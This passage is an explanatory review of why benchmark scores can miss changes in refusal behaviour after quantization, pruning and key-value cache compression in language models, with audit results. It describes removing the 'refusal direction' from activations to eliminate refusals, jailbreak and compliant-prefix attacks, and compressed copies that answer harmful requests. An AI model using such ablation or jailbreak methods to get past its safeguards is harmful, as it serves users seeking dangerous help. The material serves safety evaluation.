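# Why benchmark scores can miss safety changes in compressed language models

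## What is changed to save computation, and what the tests measure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training, and even a mid-sized model has billions of them. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. At that size, a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 GB, according to *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), which describes a compression toolkit from Fujitsu. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes about 35 GB. The smaller copy also tends to run faster, because a chip generating text often spends more time fetching weights from memory than multiplying them.

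An efficiency modification is any change to a trained model, or to how it runs, that saves memory, time or energy. The original model is the one before the change, usually at 16-bit precision. People who modify a model normally compare the modified copy with the original on capability benchmarks, which test whether a model does a task correctly. Chat models are also trained to decline certain requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. Checking whether the copy still declines them requires separate tests.

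### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a few allowed values. In the simplest version, uniform quantization, these values are evenly spaced, and the gap between neighbours is the step size, or scale, *s*. To store a weight *w*, the software divides it by *s* and rounds the result to an integer *q*. To use the weight, it multiplies *q* by *s*. Four bits allow 16 integers. A common symmetric scheme uses 15 of them, from −7 to 7, and sets *s* to the largest absolute weight divided by 7.

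In a row with the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10. If another row of the same matrix contains a weight of 2.80 and the whole matrix shares one scale, the scale becomes 0.40, and the same four weights are rounded much less accurately.

| Weight | Integer at scale 0.10 | Restored | Error | Integer at scale 0.40 | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
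| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.01 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.05 with the finer scale and 0.20 with the coarser one. The weight of 0.04 rounds to zero at either scale, but 0.12 rounds to zero only at the coarser one, which a single large number elsewhere in the matrix makes necessary. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for the whole matrix, while per-channel quantization uses a separate scale for each row or column. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) gives an 8-bit example in which the shared scale is 0.0184, though a channel with smaller values could have used its own scale of 0.0070. Most current methods for language models give each run of, say, 128 consecutive weights its own scale, which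 requires storing more scales.

A designer can also pick a smaller scale than the largest weight requires. This makes the steps finer but clips any value beyond the range to the nearest limit, which can cause an error larger than half a step. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of scale as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error. Large values cause the most trouble in the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. A few coordinates of these vectors, called outlier channels, vary far more widely than the rest, and a scale that covers them leaves little resolution for the others.

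*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a standard approximation for the size of the rounding error, which treats each error as equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero. The variance of the error is then the step size squared divided by 12, and each extra bit cuts it by about a factor of four. The approximation doesn't show which behaviours depend on the affected weights.

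Four names recur in the literature, and they are different sorts of thing:

- GGUF is a file format, used by the program llama.cpp to run models on ordinary computers. Its basic variants give each block of 32 weights a scale, and the popular variant Q4_K_M averages about 4.5 bits per weight.
- GPTQ is a rounding method. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, quantize one layer at a time and, after rounding some weights, adjust the ones still unrounded to offset the error.
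- AWQ is also a rounding method. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, scale up the roughly 1% of weight channels that matter most before rounding, which shrinks their relative error.
- FP8 is a number format, an 8-bit version of floating point. Each number carries its own exponent, so the allowed values lie close together near zero and far apart among large numbers.

GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text, the calibration set, to determine what to preserve. GPTQ searches for rounded weights that minimize the squared error between each layer's new and original outputs on that sample. AWQ ranks channels by the size of the activations passing through them. On a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta's older OPT family, plain 3-bit rounding raised perplexity, an error measure explained below, from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of channels at 16 bits brought perplexity down to 11.39 when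 Lin and colleagues chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose them by weight size. A tiny part of a network can therefore carry much of a measured ability, and a method protects the parts that appear important on its calibration sample. Lin and colleagues drew their sample from pretraining data to avoid fitting the method to a particular task, and such a sample may contain few or no refusals.

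### Pruning and the key-value cache

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network. Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. The 2:4 pattern zeroes two weights in every group of four, which some chips can process faster. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, channels or layers. Each method needs a rule for what to remove. The oldest rule is to drop the smallest weights. Wanda, a widely used alternative, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives on a calibration sample, then drops the weights with the lowest products.

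Weights take up only part of the memory a model needs. When the model reads a token, every attention layer computes and stores two vectors for that token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer computes a third vector, a query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one and uses these shares to average the stored values. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache, or KV cache. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, but it grows with every token. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at up to 330 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model that handles eight sequences of 128,000 tokens at once, more than twice the size of the weights.

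Cache quantization rounds the stored keys and values with the same arithmetic used for weights. Eviction deletes the entries of tokens judged unimportant. A typical eviction method averages the attention each cached entry receives from the queries of the last few dozen tokens, then keeps only the entries with the highest averages. Some variants merge similar entries into their average instead of deleting them.

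Eviction relies on the assumption that each cache entry will stay as important or unimportant as it is now. Feng and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, while it summarized government reports with half of its cache removed. When the scores of a single recent token determined which entries to keep, the retained half held on average 92% of the full cache's importance, but only 34% at the worst step. When the scores were averaged over 32 recent tokens, the figure for the worst step was 33%. Many methods also evict entries only once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts its reply. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompilerKV*, call this decision irreversible because no later step can bring an entry back.

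### What the capability tests contain

Perplexity is the cheapest check. The evaluator runs the model over a reference text, often articles from Wikipedia, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for the 16-bit instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The test needs no questions or answer key, so it is the usual quick check after compression.

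Perplexity can be misleading even as a measure of capabilities. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares compressed models on financial tasks. Ranking the compression methods by perplexity gave the right order for text classification but the wrong order for questions that require calculation, where GPTQ had better perplexity but AWQ gave better answers. Wanda preserved much more of the classification ability than of the numerical ability, which largely collapsed, and a single perplexity value cannot show this difference. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that perplexity can also miss changes in safety behaviour.

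MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options per question. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing earns about 25%. Testers often compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters, in which case the model never writes a reply. Kurt ran MMLU and four other benchmarks on 13 GGUF versions of the Llama model. One 3-bit version was 73% smaller than the original. Its MMLU score fell from 63.50 to 62.31, its perplexity rose from 7.32 to 7.81, and its score on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, rose from 78.93 to 79.14. Someone choosing a file by these numbers would reasonably call the loss small. Kurt notes that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour, but the study's benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness,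 and none of them measures refusal.

Perplexity on short passages and MMLU are poor tests of changes to the KV cache, since the cache matters most when the input is long. LongBench tests models on long inputs. It has 21 datasets in English and Chinese, and papers on cache compression usually report the 16 that cover English text and code, along with their unweighted average.

| Category | Tasks | What the model must produce | Usual score |
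|---|---|---|---|
| One document | NarrativeQA, Qasper, MultiFieldQA | A short answer | Word overlap with a reference answer |
| Several documents | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue | A short answer that combines passages | Word overlap |
| Summarization | GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews | A summary | Overlap with a reference summary |
| Few-shot learning | TREC, TriviaQA, SAMSum | A label, an answer or a summary, after worked examples | Accuracy or overlap |
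| Synthetic | PassageCount, PassageRetrieval | A count of distinct passages, or the passage that matches an abstract | Accuracy |
| Code | LCC, RepoBench-P | The next line of a program | Similarity of characters |

The average over these tasks can hide large changes in individual scores. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) lists task scores for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, under an eviction method called KeyDiff. At the mildest setting, the average fell only from 30.93 to 28.06, while the score for passage retrieval halved from 75.00 to 37.50 and the score on TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, rose from 20.00 to 54.50. This is one weak model and perhaps an extreme case, but opposite changes offset each other in any average, even when every item tests capability.

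Needle-in-a-haystack is a narrower test in which the tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester repeats this with the sentence at different depths and the text at different lengths, and the score is the share of successful retrievals. RULER adds synthetic tasks whose length the tester can set. In these, the model must retrieve several needles at once, trace chains of variable assignments, pick out frequent words, or answer questions whose answers are buried among distracting passages.

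These tests make up most of the quality evidence in recent work on cache compression. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of *SemantiCache*, which merges cache entries by meaning, only on LongBench and the needle test. With a cache of 1,024 entries and texts of up to 8,000 tokens, it scored 91.02 on the needle test, against 97.56 for the full cache. Teng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base their quality claims for *SlimKV* on the same two tests and a check on meeting transcripts. They report that the compressed model kept over 96% of its LongBench score at four- and eightfold compression. *VQKV* (2026) and *DeferKV* (2026) use LongBench, the needle test and RULER. Yang and colleagues describe *CompilerKV* as "risk-adaptive" and look for a "safe" threshold, but by risk they mean lost accuracy on a difficult prompt, and their main experiments use LongBench, RULER, the needle test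 and a set of mathematics problems.

These few papers do not cover the whole field, and their developers measured long-context accuracy because that is what they set out to preserve. The results do not show that the compressed model behaves like the original in other ways. In all of these tests the right output is an answer, and none is built around requests that a model should refuse. Some MMLU subjects, such as virology and security studies, touch on sensitive matters, but the scoring still requires a letter. A compressed model that had lost every refusal would therefore lose no points. One that had begun to refuse harmless questions might lose some on LongBench, where it has to write an answer, but would probably lose none on MMLU when the score comes from letter probabilities.

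### What the safety tests contain

Safety tests include the harmful requests that capability benchmarks leave out. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 along with a method for attacking chat models, has 520 harmful instructions, such as requests for a tutorial on doing something illegal. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and was designed to let researchers compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. The basic measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines.

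Plain harmful requests are easier for a model to refuse than jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap the request in something designed to get past the safety training, such as a role-play, a false claim of authority or a string of odd characters found by an optimization program. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get a reply counted as harmful. A model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with most jailbreaks, so compression may change its refusal rate on plain requests without a matching change in its attack success rate.

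A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, therefore measures over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. It contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Without measuring over-refusal, an evaluator cannot tell whether a compressed copy has become better at recognizing harm or indiscriminately cautious.

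A quick way to decide whether a reply is a refusal is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method counts a reply as a refusal even if it apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions anyway, and it counts any reply without a stock phrase as compliance, even gibberish. Heavily compressed models can produce gibberish, so keyword counts can make a broken model look dangerous. Alternatively, a judge, either a person or another language model, can read the request and reply together and label the pair. Judges generally handle these cases better, but they also make errors, and two judges may disagree about a partly helpful answer.

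A flip is a test item whose outcome differs between the original model and its compressed copy. The net shift is what remains after flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose both models refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, but the copy answers six that the original refused and refuses six that the original answered. There are twelve flips, and the net shift is zero. An evaluator who sees only the two refusal rates would report no change and miss the six harmful requests that the copy newly answers.

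### Where refusal comes from

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request about as readily as any other. Developers then teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example conversations. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce the kind of replies that people rated highly. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) points out that these procedures shape behaviour at full precision and don't account for later compression.

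*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens, but the difference shrank quickly after that. Training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. The paper also found that pretrained models given the opening words of a refusal generally went on to refuse, even without safety training. Similarly, a safety-trained model whose reply already begins with a few compliant words will often go on to comply. The first few tokens can therefore determine the outcome of a long reply.

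In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations while chat models read harmful instructions and while they read harmless ones. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector called the refusal direction, and how far an activation extends along it distinguishes requests that a model refuses from those it answers. To test whether the direction causes refusal, they removed it throughout the network by replacing each activation *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, where *r* is the direction scaled to length one. Across 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, this largely eliminated refusal of harmful requests, while most capability scores barely changed. Adding the direction during harmless requests made the models refuse them.

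This intervention deliberately targeted one direction in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Rounding, pruning and eviction are not designed to target the refusal direction, so we have to measure how much of their error falls along it.

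## Theoretical reasons why a score can stay flat while refusals change

Four arguments give reason to expect that a compressed model will keep its benchmark score while its refusals change. Two of them, about cancelling flips and near ties, would apply to any efficiency modification. Another is about averages and outlier channels, and the last is about where rounding error occurs inside the network. Each depends on a condition that a particular model may not meet, so none of them proves that compression weakens refusal.

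### Flips that cancel

Suppose compression changes *a* answers from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right on a test of *N* questions. The flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, but the score changes by only (*b* − *a*)/*N*. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), which compares quantized image-and-text models with their originals, reports both numbers because opposite flips can cancel.

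In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) counted flips under six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but the share of flipped answers was often 5% or more and reached 13.6%. Only one scheme left nearly all individual answers unchanged. Dropping whole layers and pruning with Wanda also increased flips while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

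On larger tests, gains and losses can cancel almost completely. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, ran a Q4_K_M copy of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter decision model from Cloudflare, on 31,275 questions. The copy got six fewer questions right overall, a drop of 0.02 points, but 436 of its decisions got worse, so about 430 must have got better. *Chinese Decision* (2026) found that 8-bit rounding changed accuracy by at most 0.018 points over 307,900 decisions, although 948 to 1,240 answers changed in each direction.

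Some flips in such a comparison have causes other than rounding. In *Chinese Decision*, merging a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra weights) into a 16-bit model, which should have changed nothing, altered 0.45% to 0.68% of the top answers. The 8-bit rounding altered 0.81% to 1.08%. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarts, batching and software changes altered up to 0.92% of decisions, and that 4-bit rounding altered more than any of these.

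Flips that cancel on a benchmark may not cancel on a refusal test. The following numbers are invented to show why.

| | Benchmark questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 200 |
| Original model | 700 right (70%) | 190 refused (95%) |
| Flips to wrong, or to compliance | 60 | 30 |
| Flips to right, or to refusal | 60 | 2 |
| Compressed model | 700 right (70%) | 162 refused (81%) |

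In both tests, one in five of the items that could flip back did so, with 60 of 300 wrong answers becoming correct and 2 of 10 compliant replies becoming refusals. But the refusal test has a ceiling effect. When the original model refuses nearly everything, few replies are left that could become refusals, so almost any flip is a loss.

In this example, about half of the drop comes from the ceiling alone. If refusals had broken only as often as right answers did (60 in 700), the model would have lost about 16 refusals and gained two, and its refusal rate would still have fallen to about 88%. The rate can stay at 95% only if refusals break at no more than a nineteenth of the rate at which compliant replies turn into refusals. The opposite happens with harmless requests. If a model refuses only 2% of them, random flips mostly add refusals because there are few to lose.

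A ceiling does not determine how many responses flip, and many safety tests start well below their ceiling, so their flips can cancel too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to harmful requests and let three small chat models continue. Using an 8-bit copy changed the judged outcome on 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, depending on the model, but no overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias datasets and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score.

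Cancellation on benchmarks is surprising, because on a question with four options a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has, as Dutta and colleagues point out, only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. If all 1,000 answers in the example were equally likely to change, losses would outnumber gains by seven to one. For gains and losses to cancel, wrong answers must change more easily than right ones, or become right more often than chance would predict.

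### Narrow margins

The margin of a decision is the gap between the score of the option that the model picks and the score of its nearest rival. For a refusal, the rivals might be two first tokens: "I", which opens "I cannot help", and "Sure". Compression adds an error to this gap. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin *m* flips with probability

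P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A near tie flips half the time. A margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, two σ 2.3%, and three σ about 0.1%.

The formula fits several kinds of model well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested it on reward models, which score replies to help train chat models. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 88.9% to 100% of the flips occurred in comparisons with margins below two σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that can fill in several tokens at once. Among choices with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. Across all margins, the predicted and observed flip rates differed by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points in the two models, though σ was fitted to the same data. In image classification,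 *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that 6-bit rounding lowered accuracy by 0.29 points and changed 5.3% of decisions overall, but 24.5% of those with low margins.

Margins also explain the puzzle about wrong answers. Give right answers positive margins and wrong answers negative ones, and let *f*(*m*) be the density of questions at margin *m*. For small errors, a standard expansion gives

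flip rate ≈ 0.8 · *f*(0) · σ

net loss ≈ ½ · *f*′(0) · σ²

The number of flips depends on how many questions lie near a tie, and usually about as many lie just below zero as just above it. The net loss is proportional to the slope of the density at zero and to σ². With *f*(0) = 0.5, *f*′(0) = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, about 4% of answers flip, but accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The ceiling effect also appears in the margins for harmful requests that a model nearly always refuses. For these requests, the density usually climbs more steeply from the complying side to the refusing side, so lost refusals make up a larger share of the flips.

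In the wrong answers near zero, the right option is already the runner-up. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found the corresponding pattern in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When quantization made them call tools by wrong names, they nearly always used names that the original had already used by mistake. The correlation between the two sets of failures was 0.97, and only 0.18% were new. Qwen-3.6 made almost no such mistakes at full precision, so quantization had almost nothing to amplify.

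This argument does not imply that refusal is especially fragile. It may even imply that refusals of overtly harmful requests are especially robust, since developers train models directly to refuse them. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that these refusals survived quantization while bias in open-ended answers got worse, and attributes the difference to wide margins for the refusals and narrow ones for the bias. If that is right, responses to borderline requests and jailbreaks should flip well before the refusal of a plain request for bomb-making instructions does.

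Refusals with wide margins can also start to flip suddenly, because each bit removed roughly doubles σ. A refusal with a margin of four σ at 5 bits has about a 0.003% chance of flipping. At 4 bits the margin is two σ and the chance is 2.3%, and at 3 bits the chance is 16%. But zero-mean errors of this kind can never flip more than half of a set of two-way decisions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* attributes the collapse of refusals after the loss of a single bit to narrow margins, yet one of its models lost 91.8% of its refusals. A collapse that large requires errors biased in one direction, or a model too damaged for its responses to be treated as two-way decisions.

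Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a different rule, based on sixteen models. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) states it, the margin after quantization is approximately

*m*′ ≈ *c* · *m* + *b*

with *c* usually below 1. Quantization thus mainly shrinks margins instead of scattering them at random, and Kaya's summary adds that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinking by itself flips nothing, because a positive number multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. A flip requires the constant *b*, or some scatter left over around the rule. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3, a margin of 2 falls to 1.3 and survives, while every margin below 0.375 changes sign.

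A constant *b* pushes every decision the same way, so the flips it causes do not cancel. If *b* were near zero for multiple-choice answers and negative for refusals, the benchmark score would stay flat while refusals fell. A positive *b* for refusals would increase them. Both signs are possible in practice. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made one small model more likely to continue a harmful reply and made another comply with fewer jailbreaks.

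Evidence that compression shrinks margins is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026) found narrower margins under 4-bit attention arithmetic even on questions that the original and both compressed versions answered correctly, a change that accuracy scores cannot register. If refusal margins shrink in the same way, a model could still decline every plain request and be easier to jailbreak. *Sirius-Tiamat*, however, tested a 421-million-parameter encoder, a model that picks among options in one pass, and found that its margins moved by a constant instead of shrinking. The decisions that changed were still those with narrow margins. Deleting the top eight of the encoder's 28 layers changed 2.5% of its decisions on familiar tasks, where accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 87.6%. The same deletion changed 24.2% of its decisions on public questions where the model was close to guessing.

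Razan and Shivam (2026) tested margins on refusals themselves, in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. A first-order theory treats the change in a margin as a weighted sum of the changes in the weights:

Δ*m* ≈ Σ *Eᵢ* · ∂*m*/∂*wᵢ*

Here *Eᵢ* is the rounding error on weight *wᵢ*, and the derivative is the sensitivity of the margin to that weight. If the errors were isotropic, meaning equally large and unrelated in every direction, σ would be the size of a typical error times the length of the vector of sensitivities. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam compared such noise with real 4-bit error on the first token of the reply. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that flipped, as the margin argument predicts, but the noise model predicted too few flips. Margins can therefore help an evaluator choose which requests to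 test, but an estimate of the number of flips based on random noise is likely to be too low.

One reason may be that σ varies between inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors tended to be large on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. A request with a large margin could still flip if it is the kind of input on which rounding causes large errors. The formula is also less reliable outside reward models. *The Vulnerability Window* limits its bound on flip rates to reward models, after testing general chat models as judges and finding that one changed 37.6% of its decisions.

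*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates flips to total variation, which is easier to measure and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' output probabilities. The relation depends on the density of margins near zero. In Gemma-3 models that Google trained for 4-bit use, the flip rate was 0.99 to 1.24 times the total variation across three model sizes and four collections of text. *Sirius-Tiamat* found that total variation tracked flips when weights were rounded but not when layers were deleted, so a prediction based on total variation that works for quantization may fail for pruning.

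### What perplexity averages away

Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so it can stay nearly flat when a few tokens change a lot. Suppose compression cuts the probability of one correct token in every hundred to 37% of its former value, a drop of one unit of log-probability, and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.01, and perplexity by about 1%. Perplexity measured on Wikipedia articles also covers few or none of the opening tokens that can decide whether a model refuses.

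In Kaya's results, one modified copy of Llama-3.2-3B, with half of the 4-bit rounding error, complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often than the original. Its loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.005 per token, equivalent to about 0.5% in perplexity, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* makes a geometric argument instead. Take an activation vector *h* with *d* coordinates, and add noise with variance σ² in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector is

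SNR_full = ‖*h*‖² / (*d*σ²)

Now let *S* be a subspace of *r* directions on which refusal depends, and let *h_S* be the part of *h* inside it. Only the noise in those *r* directions matters there, so

SNR_S = ‖*h_S*‖² / (*r*σ²)

Dividing the second ratio by the first cancels σ² and leaves

SNR_S = α · SNR_full, where α = (‖*h_S*‖²/*r*) / (‖*h*‖²/*d*)

α is the average squared signal per refusal direction divided by the average over all directions. If SNR_full is 100 and α is 0.01, then SNR_S is 1. The noise is then 1% of the signal overall, but along the refusal directions it is as large as the signal. If α is 4, the noise is smaller relative to the signal along the refusal directions than it is overall.

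The argument therefore works only if α is far below 1. Refusal depending on few directions does not imply this, because the formula divides by *r* and a single direction can carry a very strong signal. The paper's main text gives no measured value of α. It argues that if refusal directions carry far less than average energy, an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain why refusals can fail while perplexity barely moves. This infers α from the effect it should explain, yet the abstract presents the resulting hundredfold to thousandfold vulnerability as a finding.

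The paper does report that, at the layer where rounding did the most damage to refusals, the rounding error lay 8.2 times more strongly along the refusal direction in one model than in another. But this measures the noise, whereas α describes the signal. The difference also suggests that the noise is uneven, while the derivation assumes it is equal in all directions.

A small α is plausible because a few very large coordinates can make α small for all the others. Suppose 4 of 4,096 coordinates have the value 100 and the rest have the value 1. The mean square is then about 10.8, so each ordinary coordinate has an α of about 0.09. This would be true whatever the ordinary coordinates encode, including much of what the model needs to predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. A small α would therefore explain a loss of refusals at steady perplexity only if refusal depended on weaker signals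 than ordinary writing does, or tolerated less noise in them.

It may be better to measure sensitivity to noise, as *Q-WAM* (2026) does for models that control robots. In a typical layer, a small subspace relevant to the robot's actions received 3.1% of the squared error from 4-bit rounding, the share expected by chance. That 3.1% accounted for 97% of the estimated damage to the actions, compared with 2.9% for a random subspace of the same size. Evenly spread error can therefore cause nearly all its damage through a few directions. Whether refusal in chat models works the same way would need to be tested separately.

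### Outlier channels that share a scale

The same paper has a second geometric argument, which applies when several channels share one quantization scale. Let *R_c* be the range of channel *c*, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, and let *R* be the largest range of any channel. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* − 1 steps across the shared range, so the step size is *R*/(2^*b* − 1). Under the standard approximation, the average squared error is the squared step divided by 12:

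shared scale: *R*² / (12 · (2^*b* − 1)²)

own scale: *R_c*² / (12 · (2^*b* − 1)²)

Averaging the second expression over the channels that matter for refusal and dividing by the first removes everything except the ranges. The fraction of squared error that separate scales eliminate is therefore

1 − mean(*R_c*²) / *R*²

If channels share a scale at 4 bits, an outlier channel with a range of 20 sets the step size at 20/15, or about 1.33. A refusal channel with a range of 2 then spans only 1.5 steps. If its values run from −1 to 1 and zero is one of the allowed values, every value between about −0.67 and 0.67 rounds to zero. With its own scale, the refusal channel would have steps of 0.13, and its squared error would fall by 99%.

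| Range of the refusal channel | Steps it spans on the shared scale | Squared error that its own scale removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 18 | 13.5 | 19% |
| 20 | 15 | 0% |

The approximation assumes steps that are small relative to the values. It is less reliable for the first row of the table, where the steps are large, and it fails for a channel with a range of 0.5. All values in that channel round to zero, so the error is the lost signal, which is smaller than the formula gives. If the values are spread evenly, separate scales still remove over 99% of the squared error, so the conclusion holds although the exact figure is wrong.

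Linking squared error to refusals is harder. The paper assumes that more distortion means fewer refusals, and it uses a separate behavioural measure to check how many refusals return when each channel gets its own scale.

The argument also explains only one of the paper's two cases, the one where refusal depends on channels with small ranges. A shared scale damages those channels, so separate scales should help. In the other case, refusal depends on the outlier channels, and separate scales remove little error, as the last rows of the table show. But those channels already span nearly all the available steps, so by this argument refusal should have survived even with a shared scale. The paper places Qwen-2.5-7B in this second group, and it is the model whose refusals collapse at the highest precision.

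A coarse shared scale damages every low-range channel, including those that serve ordinary text, so it doesn't by itself explain why perplexity stays flat while refusals change. For that to happen, refusal must depend on those channels more heavily than ordinary text does, or be more easily disrupted when they lose detail.

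## Audits that test quantized weights for both quality and safety

Theory shows that a compressed model can keep its benchmark score while refusing fewer harmful requests, but not how often this happens. Audits can measure this by giving the same compressed models a quality test and a safety test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Other audits that found a drop in refusals mostly reported smaller drops, and still others found no change or an increase.

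### Steady text quality, fewer refusals

Kadadekar used six open models with one to seven billion weights: two sizes each of Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, plus Mistral-7B and Phi-2. Each model came in a series of GGUF files, the smallest being the 2-bit Q2_K. All six also had a 4-bit GPTQ copy, and five had a 4-bit AWQ copy. Kadadekar compared every quantized copy with the 16-bit version of the same model or, where that was missing, with the most precise version available.

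Each copy answered 735 quality prompts, including summarization, questions, programming tasks and creative writing. The answers were scored automatically in three ways. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to estimate how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The third score estimates coherence. The 468 safety prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks, questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, and questions from BBQ that invite social stereotypes.

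Kadadekar counts a copy as a hidden failure if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. A copy whose quality falls by between 2 and 5 points is a near case. Nine copies were hidden failures and one was a near case. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
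| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

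The study's eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies account for seven of its nine hidden failures. Two more of the eleven, both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and refusals together, so a quality check would have caught them. The number of copies Kadadekar rejected implies that the remaining two, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B, passed.

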